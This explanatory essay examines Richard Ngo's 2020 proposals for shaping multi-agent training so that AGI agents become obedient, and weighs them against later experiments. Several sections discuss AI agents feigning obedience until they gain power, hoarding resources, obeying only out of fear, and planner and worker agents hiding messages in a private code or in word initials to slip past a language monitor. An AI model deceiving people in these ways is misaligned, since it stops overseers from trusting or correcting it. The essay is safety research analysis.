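# Richard Ngo's argument for shaping multi-agent training environments

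## What did Richard Ngo argue in 2020?

Richard Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020) is a short essay about how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if it comes from training many AI agents together. AGI means an AI that can learn and do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as people. Ngo argues that such agents would get most of their motivations from competing and cooperating with one another, and that the particular score their designers set would matter much less. He concludes that safety researchers should try to shape the long period of training in which those motivations form, above all to make the agents obedient to humans.

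Ngo wrote the essay in May 2020, while he was a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in 2022, he then spent a year on a Cambridge PhD about the analogy between AI development and the evolution of human intelligence, and dropped it in 2021 to work on AI governance at OpenAI. The essay relies heavily on the same analogy.

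The essay is the first of six posts in Ngo's sequence *Shaping safer goals*. He describes all the techniques he proposes in the sequence as speculative brainstorming and has no confidence in any one of them as a research direction, though he states his diagnosis of the problem more firmly.

### Self-play and autocurricula

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores its behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. How clever the agent can get depends partly on how much there is to learn in its environment. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this limit in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best plan, which is to run stones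 along the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. Researchers can also give agents more to learn by building more environments by hand, but this is slow work, much like designing video games. Leibo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, call this difficulty the "problem problem".

Self-play avoids some of that labour. An agent trains against current or past versions of itself, so it always has an opponent of about the right strength. TD-Gammon learned to compete with human experts at backgammon this way, and DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero later used self-play for Go and chess. Leibo and colleagues generalise the idea. When one learner changes its strategy, the best reply changes for the others, so they have something new to learn. Their new replies then create a new problem for the first learner.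 They call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum.

Cooperation, like competition, can drive the process. A community that shares a fishery needs a way to stop its members from overfishing. If it appoints wardens, it then has to decide who pays for them and who monitors them.

The challenges don't necessarily keep getting harder, though. In games like rock-paper-scissors, learners can cycle through the same few strategies forever, and an old strategy can work again once agents forget how to beat it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles because of their exceptionally long cultural memory. If that is right, putting many agents in one world is not enough to produce general intelligence.

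Later in 2019, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, a team mostly at OpenAI, demonstrated an autocurriculum in a simulated physical world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek among randomly placed walls, with two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock objects in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each round lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40 per cent, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earned nothing for touching a box.

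At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. About 75 million rounds later, the seekers learned to bring ramps and climb in. Within another 10 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area beforehand and locking them there. The researchers expected no new strategies after that. But by 380 million rounds, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter, which worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they started building.

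So competition can produce skills that nobody rewarded, but those skills may not be general. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents starting from scratch and with agents that had trained on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, two that tested memory and navigation and one that involved moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the bonus-trained agents at counting hidden boxes. They also learned to build a shelter a little more slowly than agents with no training, even though hiders had spent hundreds of millions of rounds building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills had become too entangled to reuse easily, and they doubt that this game would yield any strategies beyond the six.

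### The argument

Ngo has in mind simulated worlds much larger than hide-and-seek and rich enough to support complex social life. The argument in *Multi-agent safety* has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI may well arise through multi-agent autocurricula.
2. If it does, its reward function will not directly reward its most interesting and intelligent behaviour.
3. In the simulations where it trains, "good behaviour" may have no clear meaning.
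4. The core motivations it acquires there will probably survive a short period of fine-tuning on real tasks.
5. Safety work therefore has to act during the long training phase, and has to aim at the agent's motivations.

Ngo's case for autocurricula as a route to AGI starts from the claim that a curriculum good enough to train an AGI could be very hard to design. As evidence, he points out that agents already did very well at Go, StarCraft and language modelling without showing very general cognitive skills. Agents that set one another's challenges would automate the design. This was a natural expectation for someone at DeepMind in 2020. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, Ngo recalled that the company did little work on language at the time and that its leaders strongly believed intelligence needed "grounded, embodied data". The multi-agent team held that belief most strongly,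 and hoped to go a step beyond AlphaGo by giving agents more complex environments to play in.

To explain why reward would matter so little, Ngo imagines agents that compete to gather virtual food. To get more of it, they might develop theories of the simulated physics, invent new ways to communicate, or form coalitions. Researchers would care about these abilities and hardly at all about the food. But recognising and rewarding such abilities directly is much harder, so Ngo predicts that researchers will choose a reward that is unimportant in itself but encourages competition and cooperation, and rely on the agents' interactions to produce the abilities. Adjusting that reward would give a designer little control over what the agents care about.

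Hide-and-seek supports part of this, since the agents learned to build forts even though the reward depended only on who could see whom. But the forts always helped earn that reward, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents came to value forts for their own sake. Ngo's argument requires agents to develop motivations, as well as skills, that aren't directly rewarded, and in 2020 he had no example of an artificial agent developing such motivations.

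Ngo saw a difficulty with adding a second reward function to penalise bad behaviour. Researchers were already working on "scalable oversight", meaning methods that help people judge the behaviour of AI systems too capable for them to assess unaided. But Ngo noted that researchers usually present these methods for an agent with a task to do, where an overseer can judge whether the agent did it well. Agents in a multi-agent environment gather virtual food to develop general skills, not because anyone needs the food. If one of them corners the supply, it's not obvious that an overseer should penalise it, because that rivalry drives the learning. The point seems weaker for lying, which an overseer might hope to recognise in any environment, and Ngo says only that desirable and undesirable "may not be well-defined concepts" in such an environment.

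Ngo illustrates his argument about fine-tuning with a hypothetical agent trained in a simulation where amassing resources was so reliably useful that it became one of the agent's core motivations. Developers then fine-tune the agent to work as a CEO, and they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent might lose the old goal, or it might keep the goal and realise that the best way to achieve it in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. The developers would see a good CEO in both cases. Ngo thinks feigned obedience is more likely because it takes only one additional inference, whereas losing the goal means undoing something that training reinforced over a very long time. He expects the problem to be worst for motivations that were useful in almost every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions.

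This is an intuition about which of two changes training would produce more easily, and the essay gives no experimental evidence for it. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out in reply that the intuition also counts against Ngo's own remedy, because an agent could learn to follow human instructions for the same strategic reason.

In a footnote, Ngo distinguishes his CEO example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources, because those means help with nearly any goal. Bostrom starts with an agent that already has goals, while Ngo asks how training gives an agent its goals. Ngo's agent would want money even with nothing to spend it on, because training reinforced that desire, whereas Bostrom's agent wants money for what it can do.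 On Ngo's account, but not Bostrom's, designers could try to keep the motivation from forming by building training environments that don't reward hoarding. An agent that can reason its way to hoarding from some other goal would still be a problem.

### How much rests on human evolution

Ngo explains the whole scheme by comparing it to human history. Natural selection "trained" people's ancestors over a very long time, and gave them general abilities such as abstraction, long-term memory and theory of mind (the grasp of what others think and want), along with a set of basic drives. It selected for almost none of the work that people now get paid for. Yet people learn that work in a few years. Ngo calls the evolutionary stage "pretraining" and the years of learning "fine-tuning", and expects AGI to have a similar pair of stages. (Language-model developers use "pretraining" more narrowly, for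 learning to predict text.)

Ngo's premises depend to different degrees on the comparison with human evolution. It is his main reason for taking autocurricula seriously as a route to AGI, since the one known case of general intelligence arose among creatures that competed and cooperated. The claim that core motivations survive fine-tuning depends on the comparison even more, because Ngo's reason for it is that people's biological drives are robust in roughly the same way. The prediction about unrewarded behaviour has independent support from the hide-and-seek results. The worry that good behaviour is ill-defined depends little on evolution, since it follows from the purpose of the simulated tasks.

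Ngo also infers from the comparison that an agent with the right general skills would need little extra training to do valuable work. The hide-and-seek agents are poor evidence for this because they made only slight gains on three of five tasks. But they were also tiny by later standards, so they aren't strong evidence against it.

Ngo also draws a warning from evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people do not pursue that end directly. He attributes this to genetic fitness being too abstract a concept for human motivational systems to pick up easily. Unlike natural selection, a designer can put the intended goal into the environment in a form that the agents can learn.

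Some of this argument also applies to training a single agent. Ngo notes at the start of the essay that a complex environment could challenge a single agent much as rivals would, and he expects the two-stage picture to fit most ways of training an AGI.

### What Ngo was and wasn't recommending

Ngo mainly wants agents to obey humans, though his title could suggest that he wants them to treat one another well. His most direct suggestion is to have people, or avatars of people, give instructions inside the simulation, with a large reward for following them and a large penalty for disobeying. In the comments he explains that by obedience he means following the spirit of an instruction and not only its wording. He treats cooperation among the agents as a means to obedience, or as a sign of it. He hopes that agents which have had to deal with others will already have the concepts that obedience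 relies on, and in one of his later designs a "worker" agent is trained to carry out the wishes of a "planner".

Ngo doesn't advise anyone to build AGI this way, either. The essay starts from an assumption that he finds "fairly plausible", and he explicitly leaves aside whether anyone could steer the field elsewhere. He states his view of the risks more plainly in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, published in January 2021. Four of the claims concern training: that multi-agent training is one of the most likely ways to build AGI, that it is one of the most dangerous, that standard safety techniques won't work in it, and that it makes important new safety techniques possible. The other four concern what happens after deployment. Ngo says that all eight deserve further investigation, but that he doesn't believe every one of them as stated.

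To argue that it is likely, he mostly repeats the evolutionary argument, with more emphasis on cooperation, which he credits with the development of language and the accumulation of culture. He adds that autocurricula were crucial for AlphaGo and for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2.

Ngo calls multi-agent training dangerous because of the same history. People can be deceptive, manipulative and hungry for power, and Ngo finds it plausible that competition with other people drove the development of many of these traits. An AGI trained only to answer questions or do other limited tasks would plausibly be safer and less goal-directed. One commenter objected that honesty also arose in humans through multi-agent evolution, so it isn't clear which kind of training would produce the more deceptive system. Another answered that honesty evolved because it benefited people within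 human groups, and that no such pressure would apply to an AI's dealings with people. The objection still seems fair, and Ngo can hardly dismiss it, because there would be no point in trying to shape interaction between agents if it could produce only bad traits.

Ngo observes that most approaches to safety depend on constructing a safe reward function, and he cites work by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues on how unpredictably incentives depend on reward in open-ended environments. He contrasts GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained directly to produce text, with humans, who were selected only for genetic fitness and developed language because it happened to help. Someone who controlled the reward during human evolution would have had no obvious way to specify what people ended up saying to one another.

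His examples of new techniques include work by Gillian Hadfield and others on how agents learn a group's norms, which he considers the most central. He also lists "assistance games", in which researchers treat training as a game between a human and an AI so that the human can better guide the AI's behavior. His last example is his own tentative ideas about selecting for obedience.

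## How could training environments be designed to produce obedient agents?

### Instructions inside the simulation

Ngo's simplest proposal is to reward agents heavily for following human instructions inside the simulation, and its success depends on which instructions people give. Suppose the agents in a food-gathering world have already learned to hoard. If a human tells them to gather more, the reward for complying will reinforce hoarding as much as obedience. If the human tells them to give their stores away, only obedience earns the reward. *Multi-agent safety* therefore proposes that instructions frequently oppose the agents' existing motivations, so that only following instructions reliably earns reward. The instructions needn't resemble anything people want in the real world. Ngo thinks it could even help to include some that nobody would want a real-world AI to follow, because those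 separate obedience most clearly from other motives.

The word "frequently" matters here, judging by a simpler version of the problem studied in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). The agent is a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always heads for the corner does nearly as well as one that looks for cheese. When the researchers drew mazes at random, mice learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was outside the corner in at least about 10 per cent of them. A second environment, with keys and chests, had a similar threshold, and a third needed only about 1 per cent. This happens because training never finds a perfect agent. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in one maze out of a thousand, an agent with the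 wrong goal loses at most 0.001 on average, which may be too little for training to ever correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the mazes adversarially. Their method favours mazes with high "regret", meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese has moved, so it gets more practice on them. In the corner environment, every version of the method worked when only 1 per cent of the original mazes separated the two goals. But in the keys and chests environment, one version did worse than random selection because it estimated the best possible score poorly from the agent's own attempts. These results are encouraging for Ngo, since a similar process could search for instructions that expose a disobedient agent. But the method assumes that the reward is correct in those rare cases,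 so something has to judge whether an agent followed the instruction.

An automatic judge of obedience could easily reward the wrong behavior. One commenter on Ngo's essay imagines telling virtual agents to jump and selecting those that stay off the ground longest. The agents learn to jump off cliffs or climb trees. The commenter also points out that if agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". This would push the others to distrust any instruction that doesn't match the exact format they are used to. Human judges would do better, but Ngo expects human oversight to be too expensive for more than a small minority of training time. For the rest, agents would have to learn obedience by interacting with one another.

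### Changing who meets whom

Ngo's next post in *Shaping safer goals*, from September 2020, is about how to arrange that. He proposes structural modifications, which are changes to the environment (such as who sees what, or who can talk to whom) that affect which traits are advantageous. His main example is the evolution of altruism, for which he draws on a model from *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, by the biologists Fletcher and Doebeli (2009).

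In the model, individuals play in groups of N. Each helper pays a cost c and adds a benefit b to a common pool, which the whole group shares equally. Non-helpers pay nothing and get the same share, so within any mixed group they do better than the helpers. But helpers can still spread through the population if they tend to land in more helpful groups. Let h be the average number of other helpers in a helper's group, and s the average number of helpers in a non-helper's group. Helpers increase when

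((h + 1)/N − s/N) × b > c.

The first fraction is the probability that a helper receives help from any given member of its group, counting itself, and the second is the same probability for a non-helper. If a helper loses 1 by helping and the recipient gains 3, the difference between the two probabilities has to be more than a third.

Suppose that in groups of five, helpers have two other helpers in their group on average and non-helpers have one. The share of helpers is then 3/5 in a helper's group and 1/5 in a non-helper's, a gap of 0.4. Since 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 that a helper gives up, helping pays off. A helper receives 1.8 from the pool and is left with 0.8, while a non-helper gets 0.6. If the groups form at random from a large population, both types meet equally many helpers and the gap falls to 1/5. The helpers then die out, because 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is less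 than 1.

Fletcher and Doebeli call this association between helpers and the help they receive "assortment". Their basic model has a single round, although Ngo describes it as relying on repeated games. Repetition can produce assortment, but so can individuals staying close to where they were born, because helpers then mostly meet their own helpful relatives. Ngo lists several sources in humans: people recognise kin, watch how others behave, pass on what they have seen, send costly signals of goodwill and choose their partners. He argues that evolution would have produced different people under different conditions. If our ancestors had been able to observe each other's brains directly, he thinks we would be much more altruistic. He offers such cases as intuition pumps, and doesn't think these interventions are robust enough to make AGI safe.

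Experiments with artificial agents support the idea that such conditions matter. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Rachum, Nakar and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents on Chicken, a game in which each player does best by being aggressive towards someone who yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Agents met in random pairs and saw only a number identifying their opponent. The populations settled into 248 different pecking orders, of which only 17 contained cycles. The pecking orders weakened as the researchers more often replaced the opponent's number with a random one. So changing what agents could see, without changing the payoffs, altered how they treated one another. But which agents became dominant was arbitrary, and Ngo's proposal requires humans to be dominant.

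More information doesn't always make agents more cooperative, either. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earned 1 point each and two defectors earned nothing, while a lone defector gained 2 and its partner lost 1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, without knowing which it faced. The learners came to cooperate with one another, but they ended up defecting when the researchers either removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were playing. This seems to conflict with Ngo's intuition about visible brains, but it is an imperfect test, because agents saw the full strategy of a fixed opponent but only a label for a fellow learner.

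Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to extortion. An agent that faces unknown opponents has to learn to adapt to them during the game, and an opponent can exploit this by rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating on unfair terms. Newly trained agents learned to extort a frozen adaptive agent in this way. When two extorters then played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, although with one of the two learning algorithms some pairs later returned to defecting. These agents cooperate because each can put pressure on the other, so they seem to have little reason to treat a partner well if it has no such leverage.

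### Planners and workers

Ngo thinks making each agent's reward depend on the rewards of others would make cooperation much easier to get. But such agents might still learn to care about gathering resources, since resources would help them benefit themselves and their partners. He wants agents that care only about fulfilling the goals of others, and the approach that excites him most is splitting the work between a planner and a worker.

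The planner reads detailed instructions, in ordinary language, for a task too complicated to do alone. The worker sees only short commands or feedback from the planner, and has to pay attention to them because it receives the same reward as the planner. The instructions and the reward change even within an episode, so a worker that has guessed the goal still has to keep listening in case the planner overrides an earlier command. Each worker trains with many planners so that it doesn't learn to obey only one of them. The tasks vary widely enough that pursuing any other goal would score worse than obeying the planner on at least one task. Ngo hopes that the planner and worker would each be safe on their own, even if together they pursued goals very effectively.

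Assistance games closely resemble Ngo's scheme in formal structure. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines one as a game in which a human and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant cannot observe. Most earlier work used around ten possible goals or fewer, but the environment in *AssistanceZero* has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. In both set-ups, the assistant depends on its partner to learn the goal. That dependence ends once the assistant is sure of the goal, which is why the mid-episode changes are so important to Ngo's scheme.

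The planner's commands also have to be more reliable than the worker's own judgement. Suppose a worker must deliver a crate to one of two depots, and both agents earn 10 points if it picks the right one. The planner has read the instructions, and its short commands point to the right depot 90 per cent of the time. The worker can see only its own corner of the map and would guess correctly 60 per cent of the time. Obeying earns 9 points on average, and guessing earns 6. If the worker could also see the stock levels at both depots, which the planner can't see, and these revealed the right depot 95 per cent of the time, overriding the planner would earn 9.5 points on average. The same shared reward would then train the worker to disobey.

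Ngo recognises this problem and suggests restricting what the worker can see or do. That would be awkward for an AI that people want to use because it knows more than they do. People could still be expected to know better than the AI what they want, so the training would probably have to make workers depend on planners for that information in particular.

There is better evidence on the value of varied partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of agents by self-play in many generated environments, then trained a new agent to work with them, including copies saved early in their training. In one task, two agents had to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with varied partners in a single environment failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play in varied environments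 coped with new goals, but when the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both kinds of variety. Part of that gap may be due to an extra training exercise, predicting what would happen next, since performance dropped when the researchers removed it. In the cooking game Overcooked, 73 people played with each kind of agent and scored highest with the one trained with both kinds of variety.

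So Ngo seems right to ask for many planners as well as many tasks. But Zhang and colleagues trained agents to coordinate, and coordination can favour behaviour other than obedience. Their agent's internal state carried information about its partner's skill, and in one kitchen it behaved differently with a poorly trained partner, finishing one soup by itself because it could not count on help. This ability is useful in a kitchen partner, but a worker could use it to tell which planners to ignore. *PopGen* (2026) also warns that incoherent training partners can teach an agent to compensate in ways that are useless or harmful with realistic partners.

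A commenter on Ngo's proposal raised the separate problem that the planner and worker will have no reason to speak English to each other unless training penalises the alternatives, since human language is a tiny part of the space of possible codes. The commenter suggested passing every message to GPT-3 and penalising the planner for any that the model didn't classify as English. But that wouldn't guarantee that the words meant what they appeared to mean, because a planner could write sensible sentences and hide the real message in the first letter of each word.

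If a planner and a worker developed a private code, the worker would learn to obey instructions in a language no human speaks, and its obedience would be of little use to people. Rotating the planners should make it harder for a single pair to develop such a code, but the whole population could still develop a shared one. Mixing in human planners would help more, because they wouldn't know the code, though Ngo expects people to be too expensive to use often.

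### Specialisation, culture and coordination

Ngo makes three more suggestions, which he considers more speculative, based on pressures that may have made humans relatively obedient. One is to make agents specialise. An agent that can affect the world only in narrow ways has more to gain from following someone with a wider view. Specialisation might arise on its own if the groups are large enough and communicate well.

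Another way is to make learning from others more valuable. When most useful knowledge comes from the group, an agent that insists on working everything out for itself falls behind. Designers could encourage learning from others by giving agents a permanent record that they can easily read and write, which humans had to invent laborious techniques to get. Rachum and colleagues found that groups of artificial agents can pass on social arrangements, in this case pecking orders. They moved two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones and trained the newcomers. At the median, 80 per cent of the dominance relationships among the newcomers matched those in the original group, well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. But the newcomers learned whom to yield to in a contest, which is much less than learning to carry out somebody's wishes.

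Finally, Ngo suggests tasks that need large-scale coordination. When acting alone achieves little, agents have reason to follow a central planner, and since one agent's disobedience harms the rest, they may learn to detect and punish it. The pecking orders are a crude example of this too, since experienced agents punished newcomers that didn't respect the existing order. A designer would still need to make sure the agents enforced obedience to the right planner. A group that punishes disobedience to one of its own members could be harder for people to correct than one that doesn't.

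### Moving from dangerous training to safer training

Another of Ngo's proposals changes the order of training. He distinguishes four regimes, and argues that the safer ones are also harder to build AGI with. From safest to most dangerous, they are:

1. training a language model to answer questions correctly;
2. training an agent by reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games;
3. training an agent on general tasks in large simulations for a long time;
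4. training agents in competitive multi-agent environments.

Ngo proposes starting with competition, because it is the easiest way to start developing general intelligence, and then moving back up the list as the agent reaches each level of competence. By the end, the agent would learn mostly from answering questions, with much less pressure to pursue large-scale goals.

The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that training agents in safer regimes is hard mainly at the start. Ngo argues that a fairly intelligent agent explores better and so needs less frequent rewards, that designers can make questions almost arbitrarily difficult, and that an agent with some experience of a world can connect words to things in it. He compares such an agent to Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before the age of two but earned a degree and wrote 12 books. He says she could learn from so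 little input because evolution had already "trained" her brain.

The second hypothesis is that the agent won't keep the dangerous traits it learned while competing. This is hard to reconcile with *Multi-agent safety*, where Ngo argues that core motivations would survive later fine-tuning. The later stages here would be much longer than a brief fine-tuning, which makes the hypothesis somewhat more plausible, but Ngo says he is very uncertain. As a precaution, he suggests finding the part of the network responsible for goal-directed thinking and removing it before moving to a safer regime. This requires that part to be separate from the agent's knowledge of the world, and he proposes testing how separable the two are.

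One commenter accepted Ngo's ranking but thought it made little difference. The commenter compared it to choosing between options with, to use made-up numbers, a 99.6, 99.7, 99.8 and 99.9 per cent chance of disaster. One would pick the first, but would much rather look for something radically different. Ngo replied that this depends on how dangerous one thinks AGI is in general, and that he found it quite plausible that an AGI could be much more intelligent than humans and much less agentic. His reply seems right as far as it goes, since the commenter assumed that even a question-answering system would almost certainly be catastrophic. But a weakness of Ngo's plan is that it begins with the most dangerous regime and gains nothing if the second hypothesis is false.

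### Testing agents with strangers

Ngo's proposed default safety test is to put an AI in an unfamiliar simulated world with AIs it has never met. He would count cooperation as evidence of safety, especially if some agents obeyed others, and would find it most informative if the agents had been trained in very different ways. If they did well, developers could then try them on increasingly complex real-world tasks.

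Ngo wants these worlds to be rich, probably three-dimensional. In many existing tests, researchers label some action as misbehaviour and check whether the agent takes it, but a simple agent can take the action without understanding what it is doing. To misbehave deliberately, an agent must predict the consequences of its actions and have some idea of what others think. He also suggests borrowing from evolutionary biologists, who predict when animals will help or harm each other from how closely related they are. Researchers could analyse agents' incentives in a similar way and check the resulting predictions in the simulations. He is less hopeful about bargaining theory, because its standard games leave out repeated dealings, reputation and the way training keeps changing the players.

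Zhang and colleagues already do something like the basic test when they pair agents with new partners in new Overcooked kitchens. Ngo's version would add partners trained by very different methods and worlds complex enough for deception. Because both players in Overcooked have the same goal, a test of obedience would also need cases in which an unfamiliar partner gives an order and the agent would score higher by ignoring it.

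## Would the agents be obedient to humans, or only act as if they were?

An agent that already wants resources when people start giving it orders can easily become obedient without changing that goal, by working out that following orders brings in resources. Hubinger raises this objection to *Multi-agent safety*, using Ngo's own reasoning about the CEO, that training adds an inference more easily than it removes a goal. Hubinger regards this as a case of the inner alignment problem, the problem of making the goal an agent learns match the goal its training rewarded. He doesn't think it is unique to Ngo's proposal.

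Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that training agents to follow instructions would be very different from training them to be CEOs. The CEO training comes perhaps 99 per cent of the way through, whereas instructions could begin at around 20 per cent. He added that, judging by human history, even 99 per cent is probably too low, since the last 10,000 years of civilisation are much less than 1 per cent of the time since the first mammals. (If mammals are 200 million years old, the figure is 0.005 per cent.) He also said that instructions can go directly against what the agents already want, which is much harder to arrange in a CEO's job.

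Instructions that go against an agent's goals would expose some insincere agents but not all. Suppose people order an agent to hand over its store of 10 units of food, and later give agents with a record of obedience 2 units a day for ten days. A hoarder that thinks only about today refuses, and training corrects it. A hoarder that thinks ten days ahead gives up 10 units to gain 20. It earns the same reward as an agent that obeys because it wants to, so the reward doesn't favor the sincere agent.

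Designers could try to remove the later gains from obeying. One commenter discussed orders that would kill the agent, and thought people might want its survival instinct to win unless a more specific order overrode it. Such an order tests motives better than a request for food, because an agent that obeys only to survive has nothing to gain from following it. But it wouldn't expose an agent that understands how training works. That agent could expect training to change its goals if it disobeyed and leave them mostly intact if it complied, so it would have a reason to follow even a fatal order in a simulation.

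Timing therefore seems the stronger part of Ngo's reply. An agent a fifth of the way through training may be unable to plan ten days ahead, let alone reason about its own training. If it learns to value obedience before it can do either, it has no competing plan to hide. But it must also understand what an instruction is, and nobody knows how long the gap would be between understanding instructions and gaining those other abilities. Ngo meant his 20 per cent only as a rough illustration. He doesn't explain why instructions should wait even that long, when the first fifth of training might be enough to make hoarding a core motivation.

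### Do early dispositions survive later training?

Ngo's reply assumes that what agents learn early and over a long period is hard to undo. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, derive something similar from a simple model of selection. An agent repeatedly faces conflicts between its task and a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one choice or the other, and only the copies of the agent that made the rewarded choice reproduce. In one version, the agent counts how often the environment has rewarded each choice and matches its behaviour to those frequencies.

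Suppose people have rewarded such an agent for keeping the rule in all of its first 100 conflicts, and developers then move it to a setting that rewards only finishing the task. After 10 conflicts in the new setting, it breaks the rule about 9 per cent of the time (10 out of 110), and after 100 it breaks the rule half the time. If people had trained it on 1,000 conflicts, it would take 1,000 in the new setting before it broke the rule half the time. So more training takes proportionally longer to reverse, but the agent starts breaking the rule well before the reversal. An agent that remembered only its last 50 conflicts would lose everything people had taught it after 50 new ones.

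This supports Ngo's point that it matters how much of training goes into obedience. But the agents in the model have only habits and no goals, so they can't follow a rule from an ulterior motive, and Hubinger's objection can't arise.

Experiments on language models test persistence more directly. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). One model learned from ordinary text. A second also got synthetic stories, articles and papers in which AIs behaved well in high-stakes situations, and a third got ones in which AIs behaved badly. These documents made up about 1 per cent of each model's text. The researchers had each model choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios involving, for example, deception or power-seeking. The ordinary model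 chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the model given good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time. On a separate set of questions, for which the researchers had written no synthetic documents, the figures were 40 and 6 per cent.

All the models then went through the same post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with good examples, so the good early disposition lasted. When bad examples were spread throughout training, their effect didn't last, and that model ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. But bad examples that came late did have a lasting effect.

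Starting early mattered less than Ngo would have predicted. When the researchers added good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training, the finished model chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on them throughout. Ngo's example of training that comes too late also began 99 per cent of the way through. But the comparison is a little unfair to him, because the good examples didn't have to displace a goal reinforced by a long contest with rivals.

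The content of later training may matter more than its timing. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports an example from only one model, with 8 billion parameters, which learned compassion for animals partway through training. Later training in helpfulness significantly weakened that compassion, while training in coding left it intact. If this pattern is general, a job that rewards results over following instructions would weaken an agent's obedience. But fine-tuning that directly penalises hoarding would also do more to remove the urge to hoard than Ngo expects. Tice and colleagues found another limit to persistence. Their good examples didn't protect models from "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrowly unsafe data makes a model behave badly much more widely.

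These results apply only loosely to simulated populations. A language model learns how an AI behaves from human writing, and a fairly small number of documents can change what it has learned. Ngo's agents would get their dispositions from whatever succeeded over a long history of dealing with one another, which could make those dispositions harder to change. The models that Tice and colleagues trained were also too weak to fake good behaviour in any sophisticated way, so their choices in a two-option test can't show whether a more capable agent would be sincere.

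### Fear, forged orders and good intentions

Agents can obey insincerely without a long-term plan. One commenter suggested that agents might obey because they want to live and know that people will kill them if they don't. Once out of the simulation, they would have nothing to fear. Ngo's large penalty for disobedience seems to encourage this. Designers could avoid part of the problem by letting a disobedient agent suffer no visible consequence inside the simulation, while the training algorithm afterwards makes its behaviour less likely next time. The agent would then get no practice in obeying out of fear.

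The same commenter's examples, in which agents jump off cliffs to satisfy an order or shout fake orders from a tree, also raise doubts about how agents would behave after training. An agent that has learned to trust only one exact format might ignore a real person who phrases a request differently. An agent trained by a crude automatic judge might follow wording so literally that people couldn't safely give it an ordinary instruction.

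Another commenter asked whether "intent alignment", meaning that an agent does what a human wants, would be a better target than obedience. Ngo thought the two were fairly similar, since he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction. He preferred "obedience" because an agent that does what people want might act before anyone asked it to. The commenter had been picturing an agent with too little initiative to ask clarifying questions, and was satisfied by Ngo's explanation.

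Obedience has a practical advantage here, because designers can observe people's instructions but not their wishes. However, an obedient agent may also carry out harmful orders, and Ngo's idea of training on orders that nobody would want in the real world could make this worse. Developers might add a few prohibitions that no order can override. Brennan and colleagues find that a built-in prohibition can prevent a violation that would end a deployment, and later experience can't weaken it. But it also can't adapt if the designers got the rule wrong.

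### Honest with one another, or with people?

Even sincere cooperation might not extend to humans. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) raises the concern that agents could learn to cooperate with each other but not with us, much as people might not be very cooperative with aliens. This is a particular risk for Ngo's planners and workers, because most of the planners would be AIs, as human planners are too expensive.

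The two commenters who disagreed about honesty under *Eight claims* also discussed a similar question. The more optimistic one suggested that multi-agent training might contain the group pressures that made humans honest. The other thought deception would probably prevail even among AIs, unless something in training played the role that kinship plays in evolution, and quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane to explain that role.

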